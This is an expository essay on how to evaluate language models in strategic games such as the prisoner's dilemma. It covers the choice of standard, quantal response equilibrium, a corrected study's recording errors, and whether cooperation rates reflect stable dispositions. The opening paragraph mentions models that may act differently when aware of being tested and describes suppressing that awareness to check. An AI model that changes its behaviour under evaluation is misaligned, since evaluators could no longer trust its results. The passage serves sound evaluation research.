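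Evaluators need a similar comparison to check whether awareness of the test affects play. They can keep the prompt fixed and suppress the model's internal signs of awareness in a random half of the games, as Anthropic did. In the other half, they can change the model's internal activity by the same amount in a random direction, to check whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the model cooperates as much in both halves, and the suppression demonstrably worked, its awareness of the test is not a reason to discard the results.

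## Choosing between equilibrium, human play and joint payoff as the standard

The explanations for a surprising result disagree first about what the players should have done. Dresher and Flood compared Alchian and Williams with an equilibrium of constant defection, while Nash was struck by how much of the gain from cooperation the two men had missed. Researchers who test language models use three standards:

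- **Equilibrium:** the model's choices belong to a Nash equilibrium of the game it was given.
- **Human play:** the model chooses each action about as often as people do in the same game.
- **Joint payoff:** the players' combined total is as large as the game allows.

The same play can meet one standard and fail another. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models that are now old play a prisoner's dilemma from Dal Bó's experiment with people. Each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator 10. The table covers games that players knew would last one round, where the equilibrium cooperation rate is zero. The last column shows the average combined points for two players who each cooperate at the stated rate.

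| Player | Cooperation, % | Difference from people, points | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 10.3 | 70 |
| People | 10.3 | 0 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 11.6 | 87 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0 | 14.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5 | 27.2 | 97 |

The two models that played the equilibrium had the lowest joint payoff. Claude 3.5 had the highest, and its choices were the furthest from both the equilibrium and human play. DeepSeek-V3 was the closest to human play, but this may be due to chance. All the models' cooperation rates are consistent with 32 choices per model, so DeepSeek-V3's rate of 12.5 per cent would be only four cooperative choices.

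The right standard depends on what the model is for. Someone who worries that opponents will exploit a model should start with equilibrium, because defecting guarantees at least 35 points here, while cooperating guarantees only 10. A researcher who uses models to simulate people needs human play as the standard. Human play is a poor standard for an agent acting on a user's behalf, since people also defect in games like Scodel and Minas's, where defecting lowers their own earnings.

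Joint payoff suits a developer who wants agents to cooperate, but it leaves out everyone who is not a player. Two sellers who keep their prices high raise their joint payoff at the expense of their customers. Adding the payoffs also treats one player's points as worth as much as the other's. In the 1950 game, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 1½ cents. Multiplying Alchian's payoffs by five leaves his incentives unchanged, and in theory the new game is equivalent to the old one. But mutual cooperation now totals 3½ cents, and the highest total is 4 cents, which the players reach when Alchian defects and Williams cooperates.

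### Equilibrium with mistakes

Nash equilibrium does not allow for mistakes, so it rules out a dominated action whether that action loses the player 30 points or a hundredth of a point. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) proposed an equilibrium in which players choose better actions more often, but not always. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to psychologists, including Luce, who studied how people judge which of two lights or sounds is stronger. People make more mistakes when the two are close in strength.

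In the usual version, a player chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the average payoff from *a*, given how the others play, and the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. The parameter λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player approaches the best reply. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the probabilities with which the others actually choose.

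Suppose both players in the one-round game above cooperate with probability *p*. Defecting gains 35 points against a cooperator and 25 against a defector, or 25 + 10*p* on average. The formula then becomes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(25 + 10*p*))).

The share of cooperative choices falls from half at λ = 0 to 10.3 per cent at λ = 0.083, the same as for people.

If we divide every payoff by 10, the gain from defecting falls to 2.5 + *p*. People who play as before now have a λ of 0.83. If λ instead stays at 0.083, the formula predicts 44 per cent cooperation. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes neither λ nor the prediction, because only the differences between payoffs matter. We therefore need to know the units of the payoffs to interpret a value of λ.

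*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) points out that this dependence makes sense if people play differently when more is at stake. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey tested this prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (1999) and found little support for it. The theory fitted their data significantly better once they allowed players to differ from one another. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that estimates of λ can also vary tenfold between games, and it keeps λ steady by letting players favour strategies that stand out. So even when the units are fixed, λ is a doubtful measure of a player's general rationality.

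A more basic objection is that a theory of mistakes can be made to fit any behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved this for the general form of the theory in any game of this kind. Suppose two actions pay 1 and 2, and the player judges the second correctly but overestimates the first by 2 nine times in ten and underestimates it by 18 the other time. The errors average zero, but the player picks the worse action 90 per cent of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers normally assume errors of the same kind for every action, which rules out such cases.

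With that assumption, the theory makes a testable prediction. A player in a single prisoner's dilemma should cooperate at most half the time, because defecting always earns more points. If a model cooperates in 90 per cent of such games, random errors in maximizing its own points cannot explain the result, and the evaluator has to look for another goal, a misunderstanding or a habit.

The formula is just one way to predict human play. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five theories on ten sets of human data from two-player games, fitting each theory to some of the data and testing it on the rest. All five predicted play better than Nash equilibrium did. The most accurate theory assumes that players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, and that their reasoning is limited. Some players choose at random, some respond to random players, and others respond to that second group.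 An evaluator can use such a theory to roughly estimate the human standard for a game that no one has tested on people.

### Comparing models with people

Where human data exist, a direct comparison is better. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, used results from more than 500 people who had played at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. They played single rounds against random opponents and earned lottery tickets. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 10, and mutual defection gave each 5. A lone cooperator got an amount *S* between 0 and 10, and a lone defector got an amount *T* between 5 and 15. Whole-number values of *S* and *T* give 121 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, games of chicken and games in which cooperation is dominant.

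Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, played each game 20 times. The table compares their cooperation rates across the 121 games with the human and equilibrium rates. A smaller squared difference or a higher correlation means a closer match.

| | Mean squared difference from people | Correlation with people | Mean squared difference from equilibrium | Correlation with equilibrium |
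|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |
| Equilibrium | 0.096 | 0.78 | – | – |

Llama's figure of 0.031 corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game, compared with 31 for equilibrium. Llama therefore matched how often people cooperated more closely than equilibrium did, while Qwen was closest to equilibrium.

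At first, when the researchers asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's cooperation looked almost random, unlike people's. They then asked for longer answers, told the models how to compare the payoffs step by step, and had Qwen reject answers that contained logical errors. In most cases, a model had to play again if its answer was rejected. The researchers also rewrote the instructions to say that only a player's own points mattered, because models had been trying to beat the other player even when this hurt both.

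Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose among versions of the step-by-step prompt and the filter by looking for the most cooperation in games where *S* was at least as large as *T*. They considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. But cooperation is also dominant in many other games. With *S* = 6 and *T* = 9, for example, a player gets 10 by cooperating and 9 by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 6 and 5 if the other player defects. People cooperated distinctly more where *S* was at least *T* than in the other games with dominant cooperation. The tuning therefore favoured cooperation in the region where people cooperated most, which may account for part of the match.

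Different players can also produce similar averages. The original experimenters sorted their subjects into types. Of the subjects, 17 per cent always cooperated, 12 per cent followed no clear rule, and the rest cooperated only under certain payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with *S* = 3 and *T* = 12, none of the rest would cooperate. If those with no clear rule cooperate half the time, the expected rate is 17 per cent plus half of 12, or 23 per cent. A model that cooperates at random 23 per cent of the time matches this average, but it is less reliable than a partner from the 17 per cent, who can be expected to cooperate again.

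The researchers also had Llama play 320 games that the human participants had not played, and preregistered how a future human experiment should test the predictions. A good match in that experiment would be stronger evidence, because nobody could have tuned the prompt to the human results.

Zheng and colleagues give a clearer example of a misleading average. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices under four of their rules.

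| Rule for ending the game | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3 | 16.2 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| No chance of another round | 9.2 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/2 chance of another round | 27.4 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| 3/4 chance of another round | 37.6 | 37.8 | 98.7 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the models' average is almost the same as the human average, although one model nearly always cooperated and another almost never did. The first two rows describe the same game, and people treated them alike, but Claude 3.5 cooperated far more when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. People cooperated more as the chance of continuing rose, while the models' average hardly changed. An evaluator who claims that a model plays like people should therefore check that it responds to rule changes as people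 do.

The study's other game was rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs that made the equilibrium one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. People and models both chose the three about equally often, so the models met the human standard but not the equilibrium one. But the printed prompt gave only the ranking of the payoffs, with a win worth more than a tie and a tie worth more than a loss. Players had to learn the exact payoffs from the results, so choosing the three equally often is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

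The resemblance between people and the models ended when they played a program that usually repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. People averaged 6.4 more wins than losses against it, while the models averaged 6.4 more losses than wins.

### An evaluation that had to be corrected

All three standards assume that the recorded moves are the model's own and that the evaluator has described the game correctly. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found that neither assumption held in their first version, and they published a corrected version. They had run 1,855 games among seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and used λ to rank the models' strategic ability.

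The most damaging error came from limiting each response to 1,024 tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce). Some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no answer or only part of one, but the program still recorded a move and gave no warning.

| Game | What the program recorded | Kimi K2 moves affected |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim, a bluffing game | The lowest claim, which is never a bluff | 99.5% |
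| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defection | 78% |
| Sealed-bid auction | A bid of half the item's value to the player | 88.8% |
| Choosing the same word | Stray text, such as "word" | 83.5% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first version ranked Kimi K2 highest and gave it a λ of 1.10, with every other model near zero. But the program had entered most of Kimi K2's defections when the model gave no answer, and these earned 5 points each time the opponent cooperated. In the auction, the program's default bid of half the value was also the equilibrium bid, so a model that never answered would have appeared to play perfectly. These errors belong with the explanation that players did not understand the game, but a comprehension quiz might have missed them, because a model can know the rules and still run out of tokens before it moves.

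Dresher and Flood's explanation, that equilibrium theory is wrong about how people choose, requires the right equilibrium to compare with. In Strategic Claim, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player can also challenge the other's claim, gaining 4 points if it was a bluff and losing 2 if it was honest. If a claim is a bluff with probability *q*, a challenge earns on average

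4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 2.

This is zero when *q* is 1/3. Players would always challenge if bluffs were more common, and never if they were rarer. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, exactly a third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are bluffs.

Players who hold 3, 4, 5 or 6 claim honestly, and those who hold 1 or 2 always bluff. Each honest claim level has a probability of 1/6 and can support bluffs with half that probability, or 1/12. Together, the four levels support bluffs with probability 4/12, which equals the probability of holding a 1 or a 2. Among players who hold 3 or less, two of the three possible numbers lead to a bluff, so the target bluffing rate for this group is 2/3.

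The first version gave this target as 0.340 because it used payoffs that differed from those in the program. It reported that the models had reached 0.353 by the last rounds, within 4 per cent of the target, but that figure was low partly because the program had counted empty answers as honest claims. Together, these two unrelated errors made the prediction look confirmed. Among genuine answers, the rate in rounds 9 and 10 was 0.515, well short of 2/3.

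Even a bluffing rate near 2/3 would not show that a model was playing the equilibrium. Claude Haiku came fairly close, bluffing 73 per cent of the time when it held 3 or less. But it bluffed 50 per cent of the time with a 1, 82 per cent with a 2 and 88 per cent with a 3, whereas the equilibrium rates are 100, 100 and 0 per cent. Luce's objection to averages applies here too. On data held back for testing, one fixed bluffing rate per model predicted choices at least as well as quantal response equilibrium did.

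Nash's objection, that the players were in a different game, applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The first version scored the models as if they had been told that play could not go past round 15. Backward induction would then require constant defection, so that version treated their cooperation as a departure from equilibrium. The corrected version drops that comparison. Among genuine answers, cooperation stayed at 89 per cent or higher in every block of rounds.

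The corrected λ for the prisoner's dilemma is zero for all six models that still have an estimate. A λ of zero normally means random play, but most of these models cooperated steadily. The estimate stopped at zero, its lowest possible value, because the method treated each round as a separate game, and no positive λ allows more than 50 per cent cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also withdrew their claim that the models fell below a human range of 1.0 to 2.5, and now describe λ as dependent on the payoff scale.

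A correction reversed the result on framing. The first version reported that Claude Haiku stopped bluffing when a formal or minimal description replaced the story, with its rate falling from 0.59 to zero. But the records of the reworded games lacked a field that the analysis needed, and the program output zero when it found no data. In the raw records, Claude Haiku's bluffing rate stayed near 0.59, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.08 to about 0.65. Each version of the prompt had only ten games per model, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

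The researchers withdrew one finding from the first version, a correlation of −0.95 between the models' ratings in the bluffing game and in a game about predicting a partner's confidence. After they removed unreliable data, only four models had valid ratings in both games. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation would have a two-sided probability of 2/24, or 8 per cent, of arising by chance.

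### What a report should publish

Luce could reanalyse the 1952 coalition experiments because Kalisch and his colleagues had printed their raw tables. A report that gives only cooperation rates and λ does not allow such a reanalysis. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have now released the transcripts of all 1,855 games and a record of which moves were valid. A reader with the right material could have seen each of their main errors.

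| What to publish | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every raw answer beside the move recorded for it | Empty answers counted as moves |
| The full prompt for each round | A horizon the players did not know |
| The payoff rules in the program and the calculation of the equilibrium | A target for a different game |
| The number of valid moves behind each percentage | A rate of zero calculated from no data |

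Evaluators who filter answers, as Cera Palatsi and colleagues did, should also publish the rejected answers so that readers can check whether the filter removed one kind of choice more often than another.

Publishing data does not guarantee that anyone will check it. The first version of the bluffing study also linked to its code and data, yet it contained errors. But published data matters more for language models than for most human experiments, because companies withdraw old models. Two of the seven models in this study have already been retired, so nobody can rerun their games.

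Evaluators can catch some of these errors before publication by running three artificial players through the whole program: one that returns only empty answers, one that chooses at random, and one that plays the calculated equilibrium. If the empty player receives any score, the program is supplying moves that the player never made. If a best reply to the equilibrium player earns more than the equilibrium payoff, the target is wrong. The first version's target would have failed this test, since an opponent could have gained about one extra point a round against it.

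## Whether play in one game reveals a lasting disposition

Even a correctly recorded cooperation rate comes from one game with particular partners. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* points out that a rate measured with one set of payoffs may depend on their scale and wording. The model may also be following a rule that would produce a different rate in another setting. The rate may therefore not hold when the model negotiates a contract or advises on a crisis, though an evaluator who treats it as a fact about the model would expect it to. Psychologists faced the same problem with people in the 1960s.

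### Three hundred rounds

The best case for laboratory games comes from Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 work. They had pairs of students at the University of Michigan play the same prisoner's dilemma 300 times, long enough for cooperation to recover from its early fall, and gave different pairs different payoffs. In three of the games, each player gained 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player gained 2, 10 or 50, depending on the game, and the other lost the same amount. Students cooperated most when the defector's gain was 2 and least when it was 50. Bored or confused players would be unlikely to respond to payoffs in such an orderly way.

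Rapoport and Chammah also calculated how often players cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. They called the rate after mutual cooperation trustworthiness, the rate after cooperating alone forgiveness, the rate after defecting alone repentance, and the rate after mutual defection trust. These four rates help separate a player's own habits from the partner's behaviour.

Suppose a player cooperates 90 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 40 per cent after defecting alone, and 20 per cent after either other result. If the partner always cooperates, the player's long-run cooperation rate *p* satisfies *p* = 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), so *p* is 80 per cent. If the partner always defects, the rate is 20 per cent. The player follows the same rule in both cases, so neither rate alone describes the player.

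In long games, a player's rate of cooperation depends even more on the partner. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues report in *War Hawks and Peace Doves* that most pairs eventually settle into long runs of either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

### Personality tests

If play reveals a lasting disposition, people who differ in relevant ways outside the laboratory should also play differently. Pilisuk and colleagues tested this with 64 pairs of male students. Each player had 20 chips and decided how many to turn over. For each chip turned over, the player lost one unit and the partner gained two. The pair's combined total was highest when both turned over all 20, but each player did better individually by turning over none, whatever the partner did.

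By the last five of 55 rounds, 26 pairs were cooperating almost fully, 17 were hardly cooperating, and 21 were in between. The researchers had measured self-acceptance, willingness to gamble money, willingness to take social risks, tolerance for ambiguity and internationalism. None of these measures distinguished the three groups, even when the chips represented missiles and factories. One active supporter of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense and explained that he had felt the challenge of the game.

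The researchers found that pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to end up cooperating. They had looked for several other relationships without success, so this one needed a new experiment to confirm it. They could also have missed a real effect of personality, because they classified pairs by their final rounds, after the partners had influenced each other. But the tests predicted overall cooperation only slightly better than they predicted play in the final rounds, with no correlation as large as 0.4.

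Earlier studies had given conflicting results, so Mack (1969) tested a wider range of traits. He gave 192 students at the University of Stirling five personality tests covering 53 traits. The students then played 30 rounds of a version of Deutsch and Krauss's trucking game, in which two players each try to get a truck to its destination quickly but must share a one-lane road. Six traits, including emotional stability, radicalism and cooperativeness, appeared to be related to play.

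Six traits is not many for such a wide search. Mack reports effects on four measures of play: the pair's total earnings, the time taken, the number of concessions and the first choice of route. Suppose he tested every trait against every measure at the usual 5 per cent level, and no trait had any real effect. About ten traits would still be related to at least one measure by chance if the measures were independent, and about three if they always agreed. Mack recommended further study of the six traits, which is as much as his results can support.

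Games may measure a lasting disposition even if play is only weakly linked to questionnaire answers, because the questionnaires may be poor measures. Comparing play with conduct outside the laboratory is a more direct test, but these results conflict too. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) cites Karlan's finding that trustworthiness in a trust game can predict whether people repay loans, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's finding that games of this kind did not predict small good deeds in real life. Repaying a loan closely resembles returning money in a trust game, so how well play predicts conduct may depend on how similar the two situations are.

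### Critics of the laboratory and RAND's crisis games

By the 1970s, psychologists were questioning this line of research. Charlan Nemeth argued in 1972 that the prisoner's dilemma was a poor way to study bargaining. Players usually have only two moves and cannot explain them, so a defection may be greed, self-protection or an attempt to get the other player's attention. Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel complained in 1977 that researchers had made little effort to connect their games to life outside the laboratory. They proposed that people cooperate when they want mutual cooperation and also expect it from the other player. On this account, a trusting person may defect against a suspicious partner, and someone may play differently with a new partner while keeping the same goals.

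RAND had already compared a more realistic kind of game with the events it was meant to represent. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three exercises in which teams played governments in imaginary European crises set in the late 1960s. Players had no fixed list of moves and could choose diplomacy, limited war or general war. A control team decided what happened next.

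The exercises included much that a payoff table leaves out, but Averch and Lavin thought such games had "poor predictive qualities". Players did not feel the emotions of a real crisis and usually lacked the experience of senior officials, particularly those of other countries. Real governments can also resist or weaken a leader's decision, which hardly happened in the games. Designers also could not reproduce the surprises of a real crisis.

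The structure of the exercises also affected what players did, and sometimes determined how well threats worked, how fast the crisis escalated and how players understood their adversary's aims. In the first exercise, the American and Soviet teams revealed their contingency plans to each other in joint discussions, which real adversaries would be unlikely to do. A team that escalated slowly under these rules might have acted differently if it had needed to guess the other side's plans.

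Averch and Lavin still saw a use for the games. They recommended comparing decisions in games with decisions in real crises, and studying how each game's structure affected play, to produce theories that researchers could test by other means. A crisis simulation between language models can serve the same purpose, as long as nobody treats its escalation rate as a forecast.

### Strategic fingerprints

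Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, revived Rapoport and Chammah's four response rates and called them a model's "strategic fingerprint". They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. In most tournaments, one model from OpenAI and one from Google played against ten fixed strategies and each other. After each of the first four phases, high-scoring strategies became more common and low-scoring ones became rarer.

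In the last tournament, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash played one another, as well as a random player and a program designed to infer its opponent's strategy. All three models cooperated in 92 to 96 per cent of their moves, but their response rates differed widely. The last two columns show the earlier calculation for partners who never change their move.

| Cooperation, % | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
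|---|---|---|---|
| After both cooperated | 99.6 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| After cooperating alone | 47.3 | 62.6 | 9.1 |
| After defecting alone | 32.3 | 64.7 | 15.9 |
| After both defected | 16.3 | 39.7 | 15.1 |
| **Predicted, partner always cooperates** | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| **Predicted, partner always defects** | 24 | 51 | 14 |

The three models had nearly the same overall rates, but their response rates imply that Claude 3 Haiku would cooperate more than three times as often as Gemini with a partner who always defects. This prediction is less certain than it looks, because defections were rare in this tournament, so the lower response rates rest on fewer observations.

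The evidence for a lasting disposition is that OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments. But the gap depended on how likely a game was to end after each round. With a 10 per cent chance of ending, the newer OpenAI model cooperated 88 per cent of the time and the newer Google model 85 per cent. With a 75 per cent chance, OpenAI's rate rose to 96 per cent and Google's fell to 2 per cent. Google's model, which had almost always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation, never did so when the chance of ending was 75 per cent.

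Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as evidence of Gemini's strategic style. That is reasonable if "style" means a rule for responding to circumstances. Gemini cooperated when the chance of another round was 90 or 75 per cent and defected when it was 25 per cent, and with these payoffs cooperation can be an equilibrium only when that chance is at least one half. But if style is a rule of this kind, the fingerprint measured in one tournament does not describe how the model plays in another, and an evaluator who had seen only the longer games would have badly misjudged Gemini in the short ones.

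The short games also give very little information about response rates, since most ended after one round. OpenAI's model made 194 decisions in that tournament, and its reported forgiveness rate of 16.7 per cent matches one cooperative move in six. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so the thousands of decisions in each are not independent tests.

### The same models in another study

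Affonso tested two models that Payne and Alloui-Cros also tested, which allows a rough check on whether their cooperation rates are stable. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in that tournament. GPT-4o mini was more cooperative in both studies, but with only two models, the order would match half the time by chance.

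Affonso told the models the exact number of rounds, replaced the names of the actions with neutral letters and paired the models with many others, some of which rarely cooperated. Any of these changes could have lowered cooperation. The change of partners alone could have had a large effect, since Gemini's response rates in the table imply a cooperation rate anywhere from 14 to 95 per cent, depending on the partner.

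The language of the prompt can also matter more than the model. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) sorted models' moves into familiar strategies and found that prompts in Arabic produced constant defection most often, followed by Vietnamese. The order of the languages was much the same for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o. A company that tests an agent in English and uses it in Arabic could therefore misjudge how often it will defect, even in the same game.

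Cooperation also fails to predict behaviour in some closely related games. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not ask for less when dividing a sum. Someone choosing a model to negotiate for them would learn little about its demands from its cooperation rate.

### After a model update

A company's new model often replaces the old one under a similar name, so customers may expect it to behave similarly. Affonso's results give little support for that expectation. The table compares models from the same product line, because comparing a small new model with a larger old one would mix the effects of size and age.

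| Product line | Cooperation, %, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3 (GPT-4o), 38.5 (GPT-4.1), 6.3 (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI Nano | 15.1 (GPT-4.1), 1.5 (GPT-5) |
| Google Flash | 8.3 (Gemini 2.0), 28.5 (Gemini 2.5), 56.8 (Gemini 3) |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative while Google's became more so. The newest small models here do not fit the description of OpenAI as the cooperative company and Google as the ruthless one, which fitted the 2025 tournaments. A customer who replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, a large change for someone who expected the same behaviour. Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but this is a mistake, because the rate slightly less than doubles.

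Anthropic's larger models were much steadier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence in the study that a disposition can persist through an update, although the versions were close together and the samples were small.

Claude 3 Haiku was much more forgiving than Claude Opus 4.6. It cooperated at least 40 per cent of the time after its opponent defected, whatever its own previous move, while Opus 4.6 did so 4.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both rarely forgave a defection, so this trait may have persisted in Google's models. However, the two studies used different prompts and opponents, so a fair comparison would require running both generations through the same games.

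### Unfamiliar partners and longer tasks

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open models in five single-round games. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but came second to last in chicken. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two games was about −0.2, so success in one barely predicted success in the other. Models from the same family could also play very differently. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 chose the aggressive action in 96 per cent of games of chicken, while the smaller and larger versions never did.

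General skill may carry over between games even when a willingness to cooperate or take risks does not. This may explain the apparent conflict with *GENSTRAT*, where a ranking from betting games predicted results in other games very well. The players in that study differed greatly in skill, and the betting games rewarded skill at maximising one's own chips. In chicken, a player's earnings depend on whether each player gives way.

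The Concordia contest tested cooperation in settings closer to ordinary life. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based settings: haggling between merchants, a possible strike, an alliance between villages, friends choosing a pub, and a reality show that included the prisoner's dilemma. Twenty-five teams wrote programs to control an agent. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the players in some scenarios and a minority in others.

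The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their agents to familiar settings.

Every agent used Gemma 2 9B, a language model that is now old. The contest therefore cannot show whether one model is more cooperative than another, but it does show that the program around a model affects how well an agent cooperates. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion. A company that adds memory, planning steps or new instructions to a model should test the whole agent again.

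Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, looked for the fingerprints reported in 2025 in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers and chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to nuclear war. On each turn they announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once.

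Payne reports "striking parallels" with the personalities in the earlier tournaments, but the results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Against both rivals combined, GPT-5.2 won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. In 2025, Google's model changed sharply when time was short, while OpenAI's kept cooperating. OpenAI's models do not obviously show the same personality in both studies, though the samples are small and a deadline is not the same as a chance that the game will end.

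The descriptions are also loose enough that a match is easy to find. The 2025 study called Claude the most forgiving of the three models, while Payne's later summary of it calls Claude a "flexible and sophisticated strategist". All three companies' models were also newer than the ones in the tournaments, so the comparison cannot show whether any particular model behaves similarly in a matrix game and a crisis.

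### Separating the player from the situation

The steady cooperation of Anthropic's larger models and the consistent order of the two companies in the 2025 tournaments support the idea that models have lasting dispositions. But the collapse of Gemini's cooperation in short games, the reversals under deadlines and the effect of prompt language support the idea that play depends on the situation. These ideas can both be true if a model has a stable rule for responding to circumstances, so a useful test has to predict what the model will do in new situations.

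The simplest version changes only the partner. An evaluator can measure a model's four response rates against partners who sometimes defect, use them to calculate its expected cooperation with a partner who always defects, and then run games against that partner. If the prediction fails, the response rates are not stable even within one game. The evaluator should use enough runs to tell the models apart. Mammadli and colleagues found that this took about 150 runs in their single-round games, whereas ordinary question-and-answer tests often need only a handful.

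Changing the payoffs can show which rule a model is following. Gemini may have defected in the short games because it worked out that cooperation was no longer worthwhile, or because it was just reacting to the stated 75 per cent chance of ending. The evaluator could keep the chance of ending at 25 per cent, where Gemini mostly cooperated, and raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2.5. Cooperation would then be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round were at least 80 per cent, and it is only 75. A model that follows the incentives should cooperate much less, while a model that reacts only to the stated chance of ending should play as before.

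To test whether a disposition seen in a game carries over to real work, the evaluator needs to run the same model versions on both. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* uses this kind of design for attitudes to risk, comparing models' results on standard tests with their answers to realistic questions from users. For cooperation, the second task could be a long negotiation in which a supplier breaks a promise halfway through. The evaluator would write down in advance which models they expect to keep dealing with the supplier, based on how forgiving each model was in the prisoner's dilemma.

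Three models are too few to test whether game results predict how models rank in the negotiation, because a random guess would put them in the right order one time in six. With ten models, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The evaluator should also check that the game results predict the negotiation better than general ability does, and better than assuming that every model will behave like the average one. If they do, the evaluator can repeat the game and the negotiation with each company's next model to see how long the prediction holds.
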